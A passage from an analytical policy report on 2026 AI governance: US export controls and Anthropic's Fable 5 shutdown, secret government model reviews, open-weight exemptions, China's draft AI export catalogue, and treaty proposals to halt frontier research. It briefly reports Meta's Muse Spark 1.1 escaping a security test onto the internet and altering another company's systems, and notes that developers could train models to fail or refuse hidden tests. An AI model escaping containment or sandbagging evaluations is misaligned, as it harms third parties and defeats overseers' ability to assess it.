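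She complained that defenders lost the model too. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts and executives also argued that developers could no longer use the best tools to find and repair flaws, while attackers could turn to models that were nearly as good. This objection depends on how quickly other models catch up. If no rival had comparable abilities, keeping Fable 5 from attackers would matter more, but defenders would also lose more.

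On 16 June, during the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) later reported that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Opus 4.6 was older and weaker than Fable 5, so the order may still have kept some capabilities from attackers. There is no public evidence that the order stopped an attack.

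EFF, which wrongly attributes the controls to an executive order, also objected to uneven treatment. Other models with similar abilities faced no export control, and EFF argued that rules should be rational, evenhanded and no more burdensome than the risk requires. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 weakens this objection a little, because officials were pressuring OpenAI too by the end of June. But OpenAI could keep its existing models running and negotiate over a new one, while Anthropic had to withdraw models already in use.

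#### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Critics suspected that the Commerce letter was punishment, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the letter when it arrived.

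In August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Judge Lin's finding that invoking national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

Her ruling did not cover the export letter, which came from a different department and was based on a specific technical complaint. But the ruling gives companies and courts a reason to ask for evidence the next time officials cite national security against a company they are in a dispute with.

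Allied governments also complained that their companies had lost a tool overnight because of a dispute in which they had no part. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such episodes will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, including Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, and that Washington would do better to regulate it at home.

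### Government evaluations

Kessler told Congress that the expertise to assess models was in another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the federal government's main unit for testing AI models. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic had given it access to models before release, and it had published some of its findings.

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's summary of the article names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman responded only with a general statement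 about the many agencies involved in AI policy.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration to let CAISI publish its findings where possible. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, gives two reasons: published findings help outside researchers and testers improve their methods, and they warn American companies about weaknesses in foreign models, as CAISI's earlier reports on DeepSeek did.

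CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, after the reported instruction, so the pause either had exceptions or had ended. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. A report on it raises few of the concerns that a report on an unreleased American model would, because it exposes no American company's secrets and attackers can already test the model themselves. The July report therefore does not show whether CAISI was free to publish on American models.

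The Fable dispute showed a drawback of withholding those reports. The government said it had assessed the model independently, and Anthropic said the findings were minor. A published summary that left out the method of attack could have shown whether Fable 5 gave an attacker more help than GPT-5.5 did. Without one, users in Toronto and members of Congress had to decide whether to believe the government or Anthropic.

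### The August framework

The voluntary review was due by 1 August. On 4 August White House officials went over the framework with staff from large technology companies. Semafor reports that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. Outsiders know about the framework from the June order and from people who have seen or heard about the text. Developers are to give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the government uses the classified test to decide which models qualify.

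The government has a reasonable case for hiding the tests. A developer that knows the exact tasks can train a model to fail them, or to refuse them while keeping the ability, and so avoid review. The tasks may also reveal which systems the government considers vulnerable. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start in using new models for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. He also suspects that the framework is secret partly because it doesn't contain much yet.

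De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but argues that the threshold need not be. Export rules have long worked this way. Officials published the encryption key length and computer performance above which exporters needed a licence, but kept their assessment methods secret. Companies could tell whether they needed a licence without learning how the government broke codes.

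For AI, the nearest equivalent to an encryption key length is training computation, which the January 2025 rule on weights used. Any such threshold becomes less reliable as methods improve, and further training after the main run can add dangerous skills at little cost. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to select models for capability tests, and would update it as the technology changed.

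A public description of an ability could work in much the same way. The government might announce that it reviews any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer could then test its model on a practice network it had built, while the official test networks stayed secret. The developer could not be certain whether its model would pass, but it would know what to look for before promising customers a release date.

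The secrecy also covers information that is unrelated to test methods and would not help an attacker. De Mooy points out that the June order does not say when the 30 days begin, on what grounds officials can extend them or what happens when they run out. She wants a fixed limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific law. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and for how long.

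The same is true of the criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy writes that about 100 organizations had approved access by early August, but nobody had published the rules for choosing them. Early access to a strong model is valuable to a security company, and a smaller competitor that the government leaves out cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked contacts in Washington.

RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act set out these powers publicly, though officials can still keep a company's documents confidential.

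### Open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework does not apply to open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The review would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still ahead of the open ones.

Open models need early review more than closed ones do, because nobody can withdraw downloaded weights. A developer can fix or withdraw a hosted model if testers find a problem later, as the June shutdown showed. The gap between open and closed models is still some reason for the exemption. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, a government with limited staff should start there.

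*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported exemption, Meta could avoid the review of 1.2 by releasing its weights.

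Testing what an open model can do without its safeguards would be more useful than testing the safeguards themselves, because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Critics usually object that this makes testing the safeguards pointless. MacCarthy reasonably replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, and nobody concludes that developers should leave them out.

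#### Chinese open models

The exemption followed a dispute over Chinese open models. Some administration officials had suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on these models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against the restrictions. Many American start-ups build on the Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. MacCarthy writes that by mid-August the campaign had succeeded so well that open models seemed to be exempt from review altogether.

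An export control is an odd tool for this purpose, since the weights are Chinese and already public. The government would have been trying to stop Americans from using them. MacCarthy thinks a ban on models that fail a safety test could work, because most people get weights from a few large platforms or run them on rented computers, and American law applies to the companies that provide these services. Ordinary firms would probably comply, but a foreign intelligence service could still download the weights from a site in China. The ban would therefore protect the public more from careless users than from determined attackers.

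### Congress and the state of the framework in October

Critics of the directive mostly wanted Congress to act, and Anthropic partly agreed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in early June that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the point on the night of the shutdown, asking for a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

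The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. A 2025 bill would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

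At the July hearing, members of both parties showed some interest in rules written in advance. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

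The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system. He listed questions still unanswered more than two months after the deadline, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether a participating developer may still share its model with other governments, as Anthropic did with Britain before releasing Fable 5.

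## China's controls on AI technology in 2026

China's proposal for controlling frontier AI is public, unlike the American review framework. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that companies would no longer be able to send abroad freely. The list covers model weights, chip designs, and methods for training and running large models. The January 2025 American rule on weights did not cover those methods.

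### The export catalogue

The draft would extend China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The government first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export other technologies after registering the contract.

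*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that a company can export technology by selling or licensing a patent, passing on a trade secret or providing a technical service. China's technology export catalogue can therefore cover a training method that its owner never tries to patent, which the secrecy examination in China's patent law cannot. But the catalogue restricts only transfers abroad, so a laboratory in Beijing may still share a restricted method with one in Shenzhen.

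The catalogue has covered some AI since August 2020. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* lists the two entries added then as technology for AI user interfaces and technology for personalized recommendations based on data analysis. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. With recommendation algorithms on the restricted list, a buyer would need a Chinese licence to get TikTok's algorithm from China.

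Most additions over the next few years concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) describes the catalogue of that period as a list of technologies where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

### From the July talks to Announcement 48

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters mentioned the talks again in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In a summary of a Financial Times report, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) adds that the Commerce Ministry led the consultation, which included chip companies.

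The result was Announcement 48 of 16 October, which proposed adding 40 entries on AI, biomedicine and solar power to the catalogue. The ministries would ban exports under 6 of the 23 AI entries and require a licence for the other 17.

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson, answering questions the same day, said that officials had listened to the main companies before drafting the plan, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The draft leaves foreign customers free to use most Chinese models online, so it is milder than the access limits that officials had reportedly raised in July. The spokesperson did not name the companies or describe their requests, so it is unclear whether they brought about the change.

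### What the draft would ban or license

*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, groups the AI entries by type. The table uses the same grouping and includes a ban on AI-assisted network attacks that Jincheng Tongda & Neal list separately.

| Subject | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data"; weights and other core technology of models above set thresholds |
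| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and strategic decision-making, above set performance levels |
| Hacking | AI-assisted network attacks; malicious code that AI writes and alters to escape detection | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Chips | None | Design of certain AI chips and memory chips |
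| Computing clusters | None | Interconnects, scheduling and fault tolerance for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Media and language | Systems at least 95% accurate at verifying synthetic media, for risks from transfers of Chinese network data abroad | Other detectors at least 98% accurate; hiding data in images and video; voice recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |

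Chinese law sorts sensitive data into grades, including "important data" and the stricter "core data". China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Under the draft, a model can need a licence because of the data behind it, even if none of that data leaves the country.

Besides finished weights, the entry on core technology covers key checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, architecture, and techniques for more efficient training or faster answers. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to teach a foreign partner its training method, even if it kept its weights in China.

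Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as operating other software, with little supervision. The ban covers agents for highly sensitive settings, while the licence requirement covers general techniques above certain levels of accuracy or success. An ordinary AI office assistant would not need a licence just because its maker calls it an agent.

#### Chips and clusters

The chip entry covers designs for AI chips that use manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or better, or advanced packaging, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon in one unit, side by side on a shared base (2.5D) or in a stack (3D). The entry defines AI chips by how they would be made, whereas American rules define them by computing performance. Since 14-nanometre production is several generations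 old, the entry would cover nearly every modern AI chip that Chinese companies design, including slow ones.

Those companies may still need foreign factories, so the ministry offers an easier procedure, an automatic licence, for sending designs abroad for manufacture. It also says that the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology. Under the draft, a company could therefore sell its finished chips overseas but would need permission to hand over the design.

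The cluster entry protects know-how that is useful when good chips are scarce. It covers fault-tolerance software, which keeps a training run going when chips fail, as some will in a run on more than 10,000. It also covers software that divides work among different kinds of chip, which helps a company that can't buy enough of one kind.

### How the model thresholds combine

A licence requirement for a model's core technology applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

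- Training took at least 10²⁶ computational operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the annex to the announcement, treats the tests as alternatives, so a model needs to meet only one. Akin and ChinaTalk read them the same way. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times instead describes a model that was trained on important data and also has two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking.

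The first reading is almost certainly right, because training on important data has its own entry with its own exceptions. That entry excludes a model if the important data is lawfully available to the public. It also excludes one if the important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total, has not substantially improved core research ability in the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's answers, provided the developer takes the necessary security measures. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that these exceptions do not apply to the core-technology entry, so a model trained without any important data can still need a licence because of its size.

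The parameter count matters most for now. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and that four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters. They include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

Many Chinese models can be large without using much computation because they are built as a "mixture of experts", which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each piece of text. A computation threshold alone would therefore miss most of China's frontier models. But developers choose the parameter count, so a company could avoid the rule by keeping its model just under two trillion parameters.

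The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking can be based on overall performance, specialized tasks, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures, and that the draft does not name an organization to rank models. A cheap model with average abilities might make the top ten because many people use it. Because the test applies at the time of export, a company could sign a contract for an uncontrolled model and find before delivery that it needs a licence.

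### What stays outside

The draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or other means. The exemption covers both banned and licensed entries, and resembles the American one for published information.

For new releases, the ministry proposes an automatic licence, which it says would let most exports go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The same procedure would apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. These concessions cover only technologies that need a licence, not banned ones. The spokesperson mentioned open-source release but not new academic papers, so it is less clear what a company must do before it publishes a restricted method for the first time.

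Unlike the American rules, China's draft would require developers to complete a government procedure before releasing a powerful open model, even if officials approve every application. Akin noted in late November that the ministry had not yet published all the details of these easier procedures.

### The registration duty

The licence rules are only proposed, but since 16 October companies have had to register exports of listed technology in the Commerce Ministry's online system beforehand. This requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or lets a foreign party take ownership or control of it. It also covers exports already under way, and the ministry can add other cases by notice.

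According to ChinaTalk, exporters must state the recipient, the intended use and the technology's secrecy grade on the form. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether they are covered, so a company unsure whether its next open model counts has a reason to ask the ministry first.

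Officials learn from registration who is exporting what while they decide on the final rules. Registration is not a licence, and it does not make the proposed bans law.

The part about foreign control recalls the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar sales to need an export licence in future, even if the company moves its headquarters.

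The public consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the amendment as a proposal.

### A three-trillion-parameter model

Imagine that a company in Hangzhou finishes a mixture-of-experts model with three trillion parameters, of which it uses 100 billion for each token, or fragment of text. It trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, none of them from important or core data. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token:

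6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is less than a fifth of the computation threshold, but the model exceeds the parameter threshold, so its weights and other core technology would need an export licence if the draft became law.

The company first offers the model as a hosted service from its data centre in China. A bank in Jakarta sends questions and gets answers, but never receives the weights. The company needs no export licence for the model. If it also sent the bank's engineers its source code or training notes, it would have to assess those separately.

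The bank then complains that the service is slow, so the company wants to run the model in Singapore. Copying the weights there is an export, even if the company keeps full control of them. The company could get an automatic licence if it used its own cloud, because the ministry considers the risk there relatively controllable. Installing the weights on the bank's computers would probably require an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. A rented server at a foreign cloud company falls between these cases, and the ministry's answer does not make clear how to treat it.

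Finally, the company decides to release the weights openly. It applies for an automatic licence and posts the files. The weights now count as public, so the bank can download them and run the model itself. The training code and any unreleased checkpoints remain controlled.

So the company could publish its weights for everyone more easily than it could give them to one bank. The American rule of January 2025 had the same odd effect. A Chinese company would have an extra reason to publish a model if it wants foreign customers to run the model themselves and doesn't need to sell the weights.

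### Whether hosted access is an export

The ministry's draft would require a licence when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Access through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count, so a Chinese company would not need a licence to let a developer in Toronto summarize a contract with a restricted model. Under the American directive of June 2026, the developer would have needed a licence to do the same with Anthropic's Fable 5. The Chinese draft also excludes small versions of a model that run on a customer's own device, though the ministry has not defined how small they must be.

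Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay interpret American law in much the same way. But the ministry gave its assurance only for restricted models. The draft bans the export of models that a company trains on core data and offers as a service, and the spokesperson did not say that foreigners could use those online.

The assurance also does not limit how many answers a customer may collect. A foreign competitor could therefore try to distil a restricted Chinese model without anyone needing an export licence, although the company could still close the competitor's account.

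### Security, leverage and open models

The ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. It mainly argues that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. It also wants to keep AI under human control, and notes that other major economies restrict similar technologies.

The argument about malicious code justifies the hacking entries but does little to explain those on chip design or cluster scheduling. ChinaTalk thinks these and the frontier-model entry mainly protect intellectual property. It quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treated such protection as a matter of national security, so Chinese officials may not see the two as separate aims. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance" and covered industries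 where China has a growing edge.

The Hong Kong commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (HK01, 2026) welcomes the draft as a sign that China now has technology worth protecting and can answer American chip controls with restrictions of its own. It argues that China is not closing itself off, because published work stays unrestricted and companies can get automatic licences for deals that leave ownership in China. The point about licences is wrong for AI, because the announcement offers automatic licences for biomedicine, whereas a company that licenses restricted model weights to a foreign customer would normally need an ordinary licence.

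Bloomberg's report warned that limits on sending very large models abroad could hamper Chinese developers, who keep building bigger ones. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk says open weights have won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, but have cost them some revenue. It also says companies have an incentive to release large models quickly, before the rules become final, because anything already public would be exempt.

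The harm to open models will depend on how the ministry administers the automatic licence. If it approves releases as quickly as it promises, companies will lose little time and officials will gain a record of what is being published. Reuters similarly interpreted the draft as giving Beijing more oversight while Chinese developers continue to expand abroad. But a licence that is only a formality in 2026 could become a barrier if officials later decide that a particular model is too dangerous or too valuable to give away. They would only need to change how they handle applications, not create a new system of control.

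## Proposals to classify or ban AI research

The American and Chinese measures of 2026 mostly control who may receive AI technology, and leave companies free to invent more of it. Some critics want the state to guard the leading companies' secrets much as it guards military secrets. Others want a treaty that stops the most dangerous research everywhere. Much of the American technology industry instead wants more models released openly.

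### National secrecy

A company whose model weights are stolen loses sales, but it does not pay for the damage if a foreign intelligence service uses the model to attack hospitals. It will therefore probably spend less on security than the public would want, which is a good reason to involve the state. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for government help with securing models that companies have not yet released.

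Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to see hacking as one tool among many, alongside buying data from brokers and intercepting data in transit (Lohn, 2026, *Andrew Lohn Testimony*).

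Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two cases involving employees. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, where a training method can be short enough to overhear. Prosecutors have yet to prove the second case, but it shows a gap in the export rules. The deemed-export rule would not have stopped OpenAI from showing the engineer controlled technology, because he was a lawful permanent resident.

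The government can help improve AI security without making anything secret by law. *After Mythos*, a plan from the think tank IAPS, would have the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights. Agencies would also fund work on tamper-resistant hardware and on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. A small pilot would then test whether companies can serve customers under these protections at an acceptable cost. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the case for a pilot by arguing that security at the leading companies is weak, but that nobody should design the most hardened system imaginable without considering what the companies and their staff have reason to accept.

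To classify private AI research, Congress would probably have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, and courts would still have to decide whether the law could stop private authors from publishing. If training code were classified, everyone who worked on it would need a security clearance, and companies would have to move many of their foreign researchers to other work.

It isn't obvious what the country would gain from classifying AI research. Classification would mainly let the government choose who works on the code and punish those who talk. That might help protect methods, which researchers carry in their heads from one employer to the next. But it doesn't make servers harder to break into, so guards and better hardware would do more to protect weights.

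#### Leicht's warning

In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes "security hawks" who think AI will inevitably end up under hard state control. He does not want to argue their case, and fears that secrecy will concentrate power in ways that entrench themselves and leave frontier AI to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

Leicht expects it to happen anyway. States have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He imagines an official asking first whether strangers could train the safeguards out of an open model, then whether a competitor could distil a hosted one, whether some paying customer will find a way round its refusals, and whether a thief could get into the data centre. A company can honestly offer only estimates of likelihood and delay, for example that distillation would take time and that there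 probably won't be many successful bypasses, which will not satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician.

Governments failed to lock down encryption, but Leicht thinks a lockdown of AI could last because AI depends on large data centres, heavy investment and official goodwill. He adds that a state that controls the best AI could use it to watch everyone who is trying to catch up.

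Leicht's prediction of the direction looks fairly good so far. The White House has kept its review framework secret, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the government's testing centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. But the June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and the review reportedly exempts open models. Leicht allows for this, writing that such moves are often partly reversed but usually have some lasting effect.

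The claim that a lockdown on AI research could last is weaker, because the US government can pressure companies that need American chips, money and permission but has much less influence over a laboratory in Hangzhou, China.

Leicht would address the danger by dividing the power between civilian agencies and the intelligence services, between Congress and the president, and between outside bodies and the government. This is a sensible reply to the objection, though it reduces secrecy somewhat because each new overseer has to see some of the secret material. The alternative is to trust the people who run the tests. Semafor's columnist observes that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or check the safety of cars.

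### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from the premise that keeping a method from China does nothing about a danger that comes from the method itself. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, and that building one too early could lead to human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

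The case for the treaty requires only a modest probability of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is far more than any government accepts from a nuclear power station. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents put it lower. A reader who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand will find the treaty's large drawbacks much harder to justify. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from better AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead.

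The United States and China would lead the coalition. The draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

#### Why limits on computing would not hold

The treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

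| Training run or cluster | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² operations | Free |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The rule would not affect a hobbyist with a few old gaming computers.

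These limits would weaken every year if research went on. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year:

computation needed after t years = computation needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

After four years, the computation required would fall by a factor of 81. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would then need about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which monitoring begins. The 16 chips that anyone may own could train it in nine days. The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues implies a slower rate of improvement, roughly 2.3 times a year, for methods shared across the field. At that rate, the same reduction would take little more than a year longer.

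Progress can also jump far above its average rate. The transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. Inspectors might have no warning of a similar discovery during the treaty. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. Without a ban on research, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers to keep the limits meaningful. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is practical and consider it wrong.

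#### What researchers could no longer do

The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across scattered computers, outside the monitored facilities
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which governments could not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, new materials or robots for a specific task, would stay unrestricted unless it also advanced general ability.

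The treaty lets factories go on making AI chips as long as inspectors track them, but it bans efficient chips because they would make hidden data centres harder to find. Intelligence services can find a large data centre partly by the electricity it uses, and a new chip might do the same work with half the power. The ban would also affect permitted work. For example, a hospital running an approved model would miss out on lower electricity bills.

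Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret doctrine, secrecy orders and deemed exports as precedents. Under their proposal, an agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields, punish violations, and run a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident.

They also point to gentler examples. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed among themselves to rule out certain dangerous experiments in genetic engineering. In 1994 governments set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Both arrangements suited the scientists' own interests. But the biologists gave up only a few experiments, while the treaty would close most of a profitable field for a generation.

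#### Power and cheating

Tracking researchers and inspecting computers would give governments tools they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but otherwise the treaty would introduce the surveillance without preventing anything.

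The more serious objection is that a government could cheat by signing the treaty, hiding some chips and continuing in secret, and its rivals know this. The treaty's penalties range from sanctions to action to disrupt a project, but they can be applied only after someone has found the project.

### Checking that research has stopped

Restrictions on AI research are harder to verify than limits on missiles or uranium plants, because those are large and an idea for training a neural network can begin in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 measures that might help. Five of them, including warnings from political leaders, reduce the risk of cheating without checking for it.

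| Target | Measures | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Research leaves little for outsiders to see |
| Known organizations | 12 | Auditors, review before publication, AI that checks code, monitoring of chip-design tools | Inspectors must be sure they see all the work |
| Known chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Useless for chips that nobody has declared |
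| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, keeping research-capable models from leaking | Company security is unlikely to stop a determined state |

#### How small an experiment can be

Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett on the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips, or a total of around 10²¹ operations. The draft treaty lets anyone own 16 such chips without monitoring, and starts monitoring training runs at ten times that total. About half of these innovations would therefore have fallen below its computing limits. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

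An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. Engineers in the industry say they need bigger runs to tell which ideas are worth keeping, since some methods help mainly at large scale. A secret group could therefore find a promising method on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more to learn whether the method improves a frontier model, and that larger test would be easier to detect.

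Scher's best idea, which uses this difference, is for inspectors to review the code of training runs in the large, known data centres and look for methods that did not exist before the treaty. A small group that discovered a method in secret could not use it in those data centres without exposing itself. A government with a large secret data centre could use such a method undetected, which is why Scher calls these sites the most difficult challenge.

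#### People, papers and tools

To enforce a ban, Scher first suggests relying on whistleblowers. The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could do the same, and countries could offer asylum to an informant's family. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, so there are fairly few to watch. He also guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid crimes, though he calls this figure speculative.

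Companies such as OpenAI could still sell existing models, but auditors would work inside them full time. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

Researchers in monitored fields would send their results to the authorities before publishing, and software might do a first check to save time. This resembles the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the early 1980s, except that authors would have to comply with the decision. It would catch accidental violations better than deliberate ones, because someone running a secret project will not submit a paper about it.

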